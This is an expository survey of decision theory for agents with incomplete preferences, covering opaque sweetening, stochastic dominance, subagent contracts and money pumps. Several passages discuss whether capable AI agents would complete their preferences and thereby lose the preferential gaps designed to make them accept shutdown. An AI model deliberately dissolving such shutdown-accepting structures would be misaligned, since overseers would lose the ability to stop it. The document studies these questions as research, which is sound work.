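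Suppose an agent consults two advisers about bets on whether it will rain. Both advisers give the best prize a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. One thinks the chance of rain is 20% and gives a middle prize a utility of 0.2. The other thinks the chance is 80% and gives the middle prize a utility of 0.8. The agent strictly prefers one bet to another when at least one adviser gives the first a higher expected utility and neither gives it a lower one.

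If the agent weights the advisers equally, a bet that pays the middle prize when it rains is worth 0.34, the average of 0.2 × 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.8. A bet that pays the best prize when it rains is worth 0.5, so the middle prize is worth 68% as much as the best prize when it rains. The same calculation for dry weather gives 0.16 and 0.5, so the middle prize is worth 32% as much as the best prize when it is dry. Both advisers think that the middle prize's value does not depend on the weather, but in the agent's completion it does. Any other pair of positive weights has the same effect.

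The agent could instead follow one adviser and ignore the other, but it would lose some of its strict preferences. For instance, it strictly prefers the middle prize for certain to a lottery with a known 20% chance of the best prize, because one adviser values both options at 0.2 and the other values the middle prize at 0.8. If it follows only the first adviser, it becomes indifferent between them. If it follows only the second, it becomes indifferent between the middle prize and an 80% chance of the best prize, which is also a strict preference lost. So no expected-utility completion keeps all of this agent's strict preferences and also values the middle prize equally in both kinds of weather.

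### Ranking by the worst score

A cautious agent might rank options by how badly they could turn out. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, study a method of this kind for a decision maker who has one utility function, a set of probability distributions and two rankings. The incomplete ranking places one option at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high on every distribution in the set. She could justify these preferences to any reasonable person. The complete ranking compares each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and covers the choices she has to make even when the incomplete ranking doesn't settle them.

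Two axioms connect the incomplete ranking to the complete one. Under *Consistency*, every weak preference in the incomplete ranking also holds in the complete one. Under *Caution*, the decision maker weakly prefers a sure thing to an uncertain option in the complete ranking, unless the incomplete ranking puts the uncertain option at least as high. Gilboa and colleagues prove that these axioms, together with standard ones, imply the worst-case ranking.

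Consistency prevents the method from reversing a strict preference, but the method can still reduce one to indifference. Suppose a bet yields 10 units of utility if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and the decision maker knows only that the event's probability is between 10% and 90%. The bet's expected utility is between 1 and 9. In the incomplete ranking, she strictly prefers the bet to 1 unit for certain, since its expected utility is higher unless the probability is exactly 10%, when the two are equal. But both options have a worst-case expected utility of 1, so they tie in the complete ranking.

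Gilboa and colleagues deliberately allow this. In their example, one option pays 1 in one state and 0 in another, a second option always pays 0, and nobody knows the states' probabilities. The first option is at least as good, but the state in which it pays may have zero probability, so the decision maker may hesitate to call it strictly better. The same defence applies to the bet, because the two options are equal if the event's probability is exactly 10%. It seems less persuasive there, since a tie at one extreme probability cancels an advantage that holds at all the others.

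The cautious ranking also violates independence. Consider one bet that pays 1 if the event happens and another that pays 1 if it does not. Each has a worst-case expected utility of 0.1, so the decision maker is indifferent between them. But if a fair coin decides which bet she receives, her chance of winning is 50% whatever the event's probability, and her worst-case expected utility rises to 0.5. She therefore prefers the coin flip to either bet, while independence requires her to be indifferent. Gilboa and colleagues weaken the axiom for the complete ranking to allow this preference.

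Another difficulty with applying the method to a set of utility functions is that the ranking depends on how each function is scaled. With the career scores above, both accounting jobs have a worst score of 20 and the clown's job has a worst score of 40, so the ranking is B ≻ A+ ~ A. If the agent measures enjoyment on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead, pay becomes the lowest score for every job and the ranking becomes A+ ≻ A ≻ B, even though the agent's incomplete preferences are the same. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their model has a single utility function, which puts every expected utility on the same scale.

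An agent can be cautious without losing strict preferences. In the bet on the event, it could add to each option's worst-case score a small fraction of that option's expected utility at a probability of 50%. If the fraction is one hundredth, the bet scores 1.05 and the sure thing scores 1.01. This ranking preserves every strict preference in the incomplete ranking, though it still violates independence. Gilboa and colleagues also mention a simpler alternative, which is to choose one distribution from the set and maximise expected utility with it. In this example, any probability strictly between 10% and 90% gives a completion that preserves the strict preferences, but exactly 10% would tie the bet with the sure thing.

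### Maximal options that no weighting puts first

Any option that is best on some positive weighting is maximal, but some maximal options are not best on any weighting. Suppose three jobs score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two utility functions. All three are maximal, because each beats every other job on at least one function. If the functions have weights w and 1 − w, the jobs' totals are 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. At least one of the first two totals is 1.5 or more, so the third job never comes first.

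Whether this counts against the compromise depends partly on the agent's other options. If the agent can toss a coin between the other two jobs, it strictly prefers that gamble, which scores (1.5, 1.5), to the compromise, which scores (1, 1), so the compromise is no longer maximal. If it has to pick a job outright, it can take the compromise without passing over anything it strictly prefers. A rule that allows only options that are best on some completion is therefore stricter than one that allows every maximal option.

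It is also odd that the agent strictly prefers the coin toss to the compromise when it does not strictly prefer either possible outcome of the toss to the compromise. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a more familiar version. A worker can have $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days. If she values both money and vacation linearly, she will prefer the guaranteed package to the gamble, although she may not prefer it to either of the other packages.

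The worker's preferences violate *Negative Dominance*, the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Harvey Lederman discusses this principle in the paper on incompleteness and independence, and Francis and Gustafsson reject it for agents with preferential gaps. They argue that the worker cares about money and vacation, and that the plain package offers more of both on average. An agent with an expected-utility completion satisfies Negative Dominance, because one gamble can have higher expected utility than another only if some outcome of the first has higher utility than some outcome of the second.

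### Opaque sweetening

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a case in which an agent's completions all agree on what to choose, but it is not obvious that the agent must follow them. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone who has no preference between A and B and strictly prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B+ or between A+ and B. For the careers, the improved versions could each pay $1,000 more. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result, and the agent chooses between two options:

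| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The sweetened option gives the agent the same chance of each career, with a higher salary. Yet the agent knows that, whichever way the coin landed, it has no preference between the two options' outcomes.

Hare favours a rule called *prospectism*, which permits an agent to choose any option that maximises expected utility on at least one coherent completion of its preferences. On every preserving completion, u(A+) > u(A) and u(B+) > u(B), so

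½u(B+) + ½u(A+) > ½u(A) + ½u(B)

Prospectism therefore requires the agent to take the sweetened option.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call *Competitiveness*, which permits an agent to choose any competitive option. An option is competitive if, in each state, its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. The plain option is competitive, since A is not worse than B+ and B is not worse than A+. Timestep Dominance, a principle proposed for AI agents that accept shutdown, compares gambles in a similar way for each possible shutdown time.

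Bales and colleagues also find plausible a stronger principle, on which an agent must choose a competitive option if there is one. Suppose one option gives A+ in each of two states, and another gives A in one state and B in the other. Only the first is competitive, so the stronger principle requires it. Prospectism permits the second, because some completions rank B far enough above A+ to make the gamble worthwhile. Prospectism is therefore more permissive than the stronger principle in this case, though it is stricter in Hare's.

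A principle about preferences that resembles the stronger one prevents completion. On this principle, an agent must strictly prefer one gamble to another if it strictly prefers the gamble's outcome in some state and never strictly prefers the alternative's outcome. Francis and Gustafsson apply it to three gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
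| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ is better than G₂ in state 1, and the agent has not ranked their outcomes in the other two states, so the principle requires G₁ ≻ G₂. Likewise, it requires G₂ ≻ G₃ because of state 2 and G₃ ≻ G₁ because of state 3. These strict preferences form a cycle, so no completion can preserve all of them. Competitiveness avoids this problem because it permits choices without requiring any strict preferences.

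In *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, Peterson (2015) raises a separate objection to prospectism, arguing that it permits a series of choices that the agent knows will end in a loss. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) revises the rule to use the whole set of coherent completions together, partly to avoid this objection. *Hard Choices Made Harder* generalizes from opaque sweetening and related cases to an impossibility result, on which no decision theory for people with this kind of ambivalence can satisfy a handful of independently plausible constraints.

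### Stochastic dominance when outcomes are unranked

The disagreement over Hare's case is about whether an agent should care which outcome goes with which side of the coin. In the theorem about sets of utility functions, a gamble is just a list of outcomes and their probabilities, so "A on heads and B on tails" is the same gamble as "B on heads and A on tails". Independence then requires the agent to prefer the sweetened option. Anyone who defends choosing the plain option has to deny that the two descriptions are interchangeable.

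For money, the usual reason to treat them as interchangeable is *stochastic dominance*. Francis and Gustafsson compare a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails with one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but the first offers better chances overall, so anyone who just wants more money should choose it. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) had already argued for extending this reasoning to outcomes that an agent cannot compare. Francis and Gustafsson defend the extension in more detail, though they doubt that incomplete preferences are rational at all.

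Francis and Gustafsson first answer the argument that an agent may defer to what it would prefer if it knew how the coin had landed. With that knowledge, it would not prefer the outcome of the sweetened option, so perhaps it need not prefer the option without that knowledge either. They reply that such deference does not work in general. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that she would prefer one of the bets to not betting if she knew how the coin would land, but betting may still be irrational.

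They also accept that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, but think this supports the sweetened option. In their example, an agent chooses between gambles on becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. Both gambles give the same chance of each career, so fulfilment favours neither. The sweetened gamble offers slightly higher pay, so pay favours it overall.

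Their main argument tries to establish that the agent should be indifferent between the plain option and the same option with heads and tails exchanged. They call an agent *coin-flip indifferent* between X and Y if it is indifferent between getting X on heads and Y on tails and getting Y on heads and X on tails. The argument assumes that preferences are transitive and that the agent can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. The second assumption is the *sure-thing principle*. From these, Francis and Gustafsson prove that coin-flip indifference is itself transitive. Suppose the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, and consider four gambles over equally likely states:

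| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | X | Z | Y |
| H₂ | Y | Z | X |
| H₃ | Z | Y | X |
| H₄ | Z | X | Y |

Each row differs from the one above it only by swapping X with Y or Y with Z, so the agent must be indifferent between H₁ and H₄. These two have the same outcome in state 3. If the agent ignores that state, H₁ gives X and then Z, while H₄ gives Z and then X, so the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

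Let A be an apple, B an orange and C some poison. The agent prefers either fruit to the poison, so no gap in these comparisons could make it matter which outcome goes with heads. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the agent should be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the poison, and between the poison and the orange. By transitivity, it should be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even though it has not ranked them. It is then indifferent between the plain option and its reversed version, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened option is better than the reversed version however the coin lands, so the agent must strictly prefer the sweetened option to the plain one.

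Someone who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the premises. Denying the premise about poison is hard to defend, because it would mean rejecting reasoning about chances even where every outcome is ranked. The sure-thing principle is more controversial, since the economist Maurice Allais described common preferences that violate it. But every expected-utility ranking satisfies the principle, so an agent that wants an expected-utility completion cannot reject it. Such an agent's strict preferences already settle the choice in Hare's case, even though it does not have to rank apples against oranges.

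The formal definition of stochastic dominance needs more care than the argument does. Francis and Gustafsson define one gamble as dominating another if, for each possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. An agent with preferential gaps can choose badly by following this definition. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B, slightly prefers a dream job to both, and greatly prefers both to unemployment. One coin toss gives the dream job or unemployment, and another gives A or B. Each toss has a 50% chance of giving something at least as good as A, and likewise for B. Only the first toss can give the dream job, so it dominates by this definition, even though it risks unemployment for very little gain.

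A stricter definition removes the problem by also checking groups of outcomes. The relevant groups are those that include, for each outcome in them, everything the agent weakly prefers to it. One gamble dominates another only if it is at least as likely to give a result in every such group, and more likely for at least one. The second toss is certain to give A, B or something better, while the first has only a 50% chance of doing so, so the first toss no longer dominates. The sweetened option still dominates the plain one. With finitely many outcomes, one gamble dominates another in this sense exactly when it has higher expected utility on every utility function that preserves the agent's preferences over sure outcomes.

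## The argument that agents gain by completing their preferences

An agent may be able to complete its preferences without giving up any strict preference and still have no reason to do so. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with preferential gaps does have a reason, because it will do better by its original preferences if it binds itself in advance to fill some of the gaps. They credit the idea to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the argument is right, capable agents would tend to lose their gaps, including any that designers put there to make them accept shutdown.

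### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth had earlier taken the opposite view in *Why Subagents?* (2019), which describes an agent that keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom, and keeps a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni. No utility function over toppings can represent both refusals as preferences. Yet nobody can exploit the agent through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a trade it doesn't prefer.

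He pictures such an agent as a committee that makes a trade only if every member agrees. Each member, or *subagent*, has complete preferences and vetoes any trade that would leave it worse off. In the pizza case, one member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms. Both will trade a plain cheese pizza for either topping, but each blocks any swap away from its preferred topping. Such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options, and the smallest one that can do so has as many members as the ranking's dimension.

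In this picture, the committee always keeps what it has when it faces a preferential gap. The definition of a preferential gap doesn't require this, and other agents with the same gaps might pick at random.

Wentworth's main example was a financial market, in which traders refuse deals that would hurt them. Whether the market as a whole accepts an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth, so two markets with identical prices and total holdings can respond differently. He concluded that a system can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

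Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, recounts the argument that changed his mind. Soares and Wentworth agreed that a system can resist money pumps without having a utility function, and that it must also not pass up guaranteed gains. Suppose a market consists of Alice and Bob, and someone offers it two trades. In the first, Alice gives up a pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms. In the second, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, but together the trades would have given Alice two more peppers and left Bob's holdings unchanged.

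Soares thinks capable traders would accept both trades, and Alice would give Bob one of the extra peppers. Traders could often do as well without side payments. If Alice and Bob know that a coin toss will decide which of them is offered $1,000,000 at a cost of $1 to the other, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up. Each then expects to gain almost $500,000.

Utility functions have arbitrary scales, so they alone do not determine how to divide such gains, and the traders need some view of what is fair. Soares also grants that many existing systems, from the organs of the body to poorly coordinated markets, leave gains uncollected. His claim is about participants who want the gains and are clever enough to find them.

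### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell apply this reasoning to a shared pizza. They name the two subagents after themselves and give them these utilities:

| Subagent | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both put sausage first and cheese last, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, so as a pair they have not ranked it against pepperoni or mushroom. This has the same structure as the two-career example, with pepperoni as A+, mushroom as A and anchovy as B. David's ranking is the completion that puts anchovy above both pepperoni and mushroom, and John's is the one that puts it below both.

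The pair get several chances to swap their current pizza for another, which someone else picks at random. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that John and David sign a contract giving up these two vetoes before the offers begin. The joint ranking is then sausage ≻ pepperoni ≻ anchovy ≻ mushroom ≻ cheese, which is complete.

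David might be unwise to sign. If they can often swap anchovy for pepperoni but can seldom swap mushroom for anchovy, he gives up a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomise the contract. When John and David sign, they draw random numbers to decide whether each concession takes effect, and set the probabilities so that they can expect as much anchovy as before.

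For example, suppose the pair start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and in each of two rounds are offered anchovy or pepperoni, also with equal probability. The table shows which topping they end up with.

| Start | Offers | Chance | Both keep their vetoes | Only John concedes | Both concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy twice | 1/8 | Mushroom | Anchovy | Anchovy |
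| Mushroom | Anchovy, then pepperoni | 1/8 | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni in the first round | 1/4 | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy twice | 1/8 | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni at least once | 3/8 | Anchovy | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

We add up the chances to get the probability of each pizza, then use these probabilities to work out what each arrangement is worth to David and John. In the last row, John always concedes, and a single coin toss at the signing decides whether David does.

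| Arrangement | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Only John concedes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Both concede | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John concedes, David tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

John would refuse to be the only one who concedes, and David would refuse a contract in which both are certain to concede. The coin toss raises each one's expected utility by 0.125. It leaves anchovy as likely as it was under the vetoes and moves 0.125 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would gain from this contract even if their other utilities were different.

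With the utilities in the example, David and John would also both gain if David's probability of conceding were anywhere between 0.375 and 0.75. John would prefer a higher probability and David a lower one, so they still have something to bargain over.

The contract preserves their shared preference whichever way the coin lands. If David concedes, the joint ranking is pepperoni ≻ anchovy ≻ mushroom. If he doesn't, pepperoni and anchovy both rank above mushroom, and we can treat those two as tied because David and his partner keep whichever one they have. These rankings correspond to two of the preserving completions in the career example, A+ ≻ B ≻ A and B ~ A+ ≻ A.

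### A gain that appears in no single case

The table of offers also shows that this gain exists only in the overall probabilities. For any given start, offers and coin toss, the contract either leaves the pair with the pizza they would have had anyway or replaces it with one they have not ranked against it. For instance, when they start with mushroom and receive two offers of anchovy, they end with anchovy instead of mushroom. The contract never replaces mushroom with pepperoni.

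Caspar Hare's opaque sweetening case has the same feature. John and David have no difficulty with it, because each maximises expected utility and expects to gain. But a single agent with preferential gaps need not be a committee of expected-utility maximisers, and it has a reason to sign the contract only if it accepts something like stochastic dominance for outcomes it has not ranked. Francis and Gustafsson defend that principle. The Competitiveness principle of Bales and colleagues would permit the agent to refuse, since the result of refusing is no worse than that of signing in every state.

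The contract also has to be binding. Suppose the coin toss leaves David's veto in place, and the pair start with mushroom and are then offered anchovy. John would now like to block the swap and wait for pepperoni. If he can, David has no reason to agree to the contract. An agent that rewrites its own preferences may find it easier than two people do to make the contract binding, provided it cannot change those preferences back.

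### From pizza to agents in general

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when there is a preferential gap among the options, meaning that the agent strictly prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third and either of them, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. They argue in three steps that such agents gain by completing their preferences.

The argument begins by generalising the pizza contract. Take an agent that strictly prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. The agent adds the preference B ≻ A with one probability and A+ ≻ B with another. Raising the first probability makes B a more frequent result, because the agent now swaps A for B, while raising the second makes B less frequent.

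Suppose adding both preferences with certainty would make B less likely than it was originally, as happens with anchovy in the example. The agent can then still add B ≻ A with certainty but lower the probability of adding A+ ≻ B. If that probability is zero, B is more likely than it was originally. B's probability changes continuously in between, so some intermediate value leaves it exactly as it was. If adding both preferences with certainty would instead make B more likely, the agent adds A+ ≻ B with certainty and lowers the probability of adding B ≻ A. Either way, B is as likely as before, and some probability moves from A to A+.

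None of the possible results overturns A+ ≻ A. The new preferences can only put B above A or below A+, so they never rank A as high as A+. When there are other options, the agent also has to add the comparisons that transitivity then requires, but these don't overturn any strict preference either.

Wentworth and Lorell next consider agents without strong incompleteness. Such an agent can treat every lack of preference as a tie, so they sort its options into groups of ties, number the groups in order of preference and use the numbers as utilities.

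A utility function of this kind ranks sure outcomes but does not determine how an agent ranks gambles. One reader pointed out that expected-utility maximisation also requires other axioms, such as independence, and Wentworth replied that he had not looked into them much. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that agents would complete their rankings of outcomes, not that they would maximise expected utility.

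The argument ends by appealing to stability. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences has an incentive to change them, and an agent without them has no such incentive, so agents that keep taking available improvements should end up with a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell assume that agents can make any contract they like, that they cannot keep finding better contracts forever, and that bargaining does not break down. They offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and hope someone else will make it rigorous.

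Another reader objected that a randomised contract still misses some gains. For example, an agent might swap A for B and then, because of how the draw went, refuse to swap B for A+. Wentworth answered that the contract need not be the best one. As long as each set of strongly incomplete preferences has some contract that improves on it, an agent with such preferences is not doing as well as it could.

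### Short-sighted trading, far-sighted contracts

John and David consider only the current offer when they trade, but the whole series of offers when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is strange, and call the pair "inconsistently myopic". If the two looked ahead while trading, they might accept a pizza they like less so they could exchange it later. For example, if many vegetarians nearby would trade a sausage pizza for a mushroom one, a mushroom pizza would be worth having even for someone who dislikes mushrooms.

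Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing each subagent's utilities with the value of holding each pizza at a given time, including what it might be traded for later. This also addresses a gap in their first step, where moving probability from A to A+ could lose the agent good trades that only holders of A can make. But these values change as time runs out or news arrives, so the subagents would have to agree on a policy for responding to offers rather than on a fixed ranking. Wentworth and Lorell do not work this version out.

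Alternatively, the foresight may come from outside the agent. A designer could choose a short-sighted agent's preferences. Natural selection could also shape them, as could stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI agents accept shutdown, thinks the mismatch undermines the argument. He agrees that a short-sighted agent with vetoes can miss a better outcome. Suppose it holds A and could swap A for B, then B for A+. It refuses the first swap and keeps A. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a strategy *dominated* if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent's strategy is dominated because it could have had A+.

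Thornley's comment on *Why Not Subagents?* presents a dilemma. If the agent foresees the later offer, it can plan to reach A+ without completing its preferences, for example by following what he calls the Caprice Rule. If it does not foresee the offer, it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He compares this agent to someone who did not buy a lottery ticket that would have won. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the related point that an agent's losses may reflect its lack of knowledge rather than a fault in its preferences.

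A reader questioned the part of the dilemma about agents that cannot see ahead. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, and if it cannot see ahead, it will be content with every trade. People still expect capable agents not to behave like this, because whatever process produced them would have penalised the losses. The same process might penalise the losses that come from preferential gaps.

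Thornley accepts that training could push an agent towards complete preferences, and that this could be an obstacle to his proposal. But designers who want an agent to keep its preferences incomplete can try to train it to do so. On this view, Wentworth and Lorell have identified a way for a far-sighted designer to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but have not shown that agents would complete their own. That seems right about the version with fixed utilities, but the version with far-sighted subagents would need a separate answer.

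### Different beliefs and costly contracts

The contract also assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely. In the example, suppose David expects 80% of offers to be pepperoni, while John expects 30%. If John always concedes, David will agree to concede with a probability of at most about 0.21, because he expects to lose a great deal of anchovy. John will not accept a probability below about 0.63. Having John concede less often does not help, so no contract of this kind suits them both.

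Wentworth and Lorell note that people with different beliefs can also bet with each other or sell each other insurance, which may make a deal possible again. A single agent with one set of probabilities avoids the problem. But an agent's probabilities may be unsettled as well as its values, and its subagents would then disagree about both.

Readers also objected that contracts can have drawbacks for subagents, who might dislike bargaining or object to leaving the outcome to chance. Even without these drawbacks, people who have private information about what a deal is worth to them cannot always trade efficiently, a result known as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. For instance, David might exaggerate his love of anchovy to get better terms, and the deal might fall through.

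Markets offer a rough test of how much these obstacles matter. If a market has incomplete preferences because its traders block one another, then someone could arrange contracts among them and take a share of the gains. Most economists deny that a single utility function can describe a typical market, so Wentworth and Lorell challenge them to explain why nobody has become rich by supplying the missing contracts. Perhaps the contracts would cost more to arrange than they would bring in. If so, the argument would be weaker when applied to markets, but perhaps not when applied to the parts of a single computer program, which might share information and make binding agreements easily.

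### Trades that never happen

If nobody ever offers anchovy to a pair holding mushroom, John's concession is worthless to David. Any probability of David conceding then reduces his chance of having anchovy and gives him nothing in return, so the only fair contract changes nothing. Wentworth and Lorell recognise this exception. The pair can still complete their preferences by adding a preference for anchovy over mushroom, but they will never act on it, so they are indifferent between completing their preferences and leaving them incomplete.

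One reader argued that irreversible choices create the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose John would rather be free than in prison, and rather be in prison than dead, and David simply wants to live. Together, they have no preference between the outcome where only David is alive and either outcome where only John is alive, whether John is in prison or free. In theory, they could gain by a contract that moves them from John in prison to David alive, and from David alive to John free, but each move would require bringing someone back from the dead.

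Another reader replied that this is just a case in which the trades have zero probability, and Wentworth agreed that the zero probability is what matters. Irreversibility does not always remove the gain. In the pizza example, a pair who swap mushroom for anchovy can never go back to mushroom, but the contract still helps them because they sometimes have a chance to swap mushroom for anchovy and at other times, perhaps after a different start, a chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. The objection therefore has force when choices between particular options never arise, but much less when they arise only once.

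### Two equally likely money pumps

Thornley also argues that completing an agent's preferences may not help even when a far-sighted designer does it. Suppose that an agent has no preference between A and B, and that its designer expects it to face one of two situations, each with a probability of 0.5:

- In the *A+ money pump*, the agent chooses between A and B, and if it takes B it can then swap B for A+.
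- In the *B+ money pump*, the agent chooses between A and B, and if it takes A it can then swap A for B+.

The agent is short-sighted and cannot tell which situation it is in. Choosing A in the A+ money pump leaves it with A when it could have had A+, and choosing B in the B+ money pump leaves it with B when it could have had B+. If it chooses A with probability p, the chance of a dominated result is

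0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

The p cancels out, so the chance of a dominated result is 0.5 whether the designer commits the agent to A, to B or to any mixture of the two.

However, the calculation covers only the choice between A and B, and the designer could settle other comparisons instead. Suppose the agent picks A or B with equal probability and, like the committee, refuses every later swap between options it has not ranked. It ends with A half the time and B half the time. If the designer ranks A+ above B and B+ above A, and leaves A and B level, the agent accepts the later swaps. It then ends with A, A+, B and B+ a quarter of the time each. The chance of a dominated result is still 0.5, but half of A's probability has moved to A+ and half of B's to B+.

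Thornley's case shows that filling a particular gap in an agent's preferences may bring no benefit. But Wentworth and Lorell claim only that some completion improves on the original preferences, and the case does not rule that out. It also shows that reducing the chance of a dominated result and moving probability to better outcomes are different aims, and that a designer can achieve one without the other.

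Thornley illustrates this difference with an agent whose preferences are complete. Suppose it holds A and can trade it for something worse, A−. If it trades, there is a 60% chance that it can later exchange A− for A+. Always keeping A gives the agent a 60% chance of a dominated result, while always trading lowers that chance to 40%. But if A− is terrible and A+ is only slightly better than A, keeping A is clearly wiser. Agents with complete preferences can also gain from a well-chosen commitment, as the example of the vegetarians shows. Thornley therefore suspects that Wentworth and Lorell have learned more about the value of commitments for short-sighted agents than about incomplete preferences.

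When one of the original money pumps is more likely than the other, commitment reduces the chance of a dominated result. An agent that picks at random has a 0.5 chance of one. If the A+ money pump has a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B lowers that chance to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead. Thornley then returns to his dilemma, because an agent that looks ahead can avoid dominated results while keeping the gaps in its preferences.

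### What small decision trees leave out

Wentworth replies that an agent can look ahead without knowing what it will be offered. John and David may think carefully about the future before deciding whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, and still not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Wentworth thinks rules such as Thornley's look good mainly because philosophers test them on decision trees. These diagrams list every choice an agent will face, which agents in the real world seldom know in advance.

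He also suspects that small trees rely on a hidden assumption. A tree with two choices assigns zero probability to every trade it omits, and completing preferences brings no gain under those conditions. He expects such cases to matter much less in a larger world with many more chances to trade. The two-money-pump case gives him some support, since the gain there appears only when the later swaps are counted along with the choice between A and B.

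Thornley answers that an agent can allow for uncertainty about future offers. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that it could then exchange B for A+. If it would accept that exchange 40% of the time, swapping A for B is a gamble with a 20% chance of A+ and an 80% chance of B. If the agent prefers either A or the gamble, it chooses the one it prefers. If it prefers neither, it loses nothing by its own preferences whichever it chooses. The same method works for decision trees of any size. An agent with mistaken beliefs about the future may still do badly, whether or not its preferences are complete. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen also denies that preferential gaps force agents into dominated strategies.

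This reply seems to answer the complaint about uncertainty. Adding more choices and chance events makes planning harder, but that alone does not make gaps harmful to an agent that can plan. The pizza contract does better than a committee that considers one offer at a time, but Wentworth and Lorell do not show that it would do better than a planner.

Wentworth also observed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them, rather than preferring to keep them. This is harder to answer, and Thornley conceded in the same discussion that it was still a problem and that he was looking for a way round it. An agent that neither gains nor loses by completing its preferences has no incentive to do so, but even a slight advantage, such as a simpler way of making decisions, could lead it to complete them.

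## Decision rules that avoid losses without completing preferences

Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have each proposed a rule that lets an agent with preferential gaps avoid losses by planning ahead, without filling any of the gaps. Johan Gustafsson argues that preferential gaps are irrational, because an agent that had them but otherwise chose rationally would sometimes pay for something it could have kept for free. Much of the dispute is about whether an agent may take account of options it has already turned down.

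### How a money pump works

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (A). She prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and C to A. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

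The academic is *myopic*, meaning she treats each choice as if it were the only one. If she knew what the dean would offer, she could reason back from the last choice, which is called *backward induction*. Suppose that only the last swap costs money and gives her A−, the full professorship minus the payment. She would pay, because she prefers A− to B. Swapping C for B would therefore lead to A−. She presumably prefers C to A−, so she stops at C and loses nothing.

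Foresight doesn't help if the dean asks for the money first. He offers her A− in exchange for A. If she refuses, he will offer B, and if she refuses again, he will offer C. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so she would take B. Refusing the first would lead to B, and she prefers A− to B. So she accepts the first offer and pays the dean to keep the contract she already had.

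This pump is *forcing* because her strict preferences require every choice she makes. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. He relies only on cases in which the agent knows every offer in advance, since someone who loses to a better-informed trader may still be rational.

### Pumps that exploit gaps

An agent with gaps and no cycles is harder to exploit. Take the two-career example (A+ ≻ A, with B unranked against both) and add A−, the accountant's job at $59,000, which the agent ranks below A and has not ranked against B. Two small pumps have dominated the debate:

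- In the *single-souring* money pump, the agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A−.
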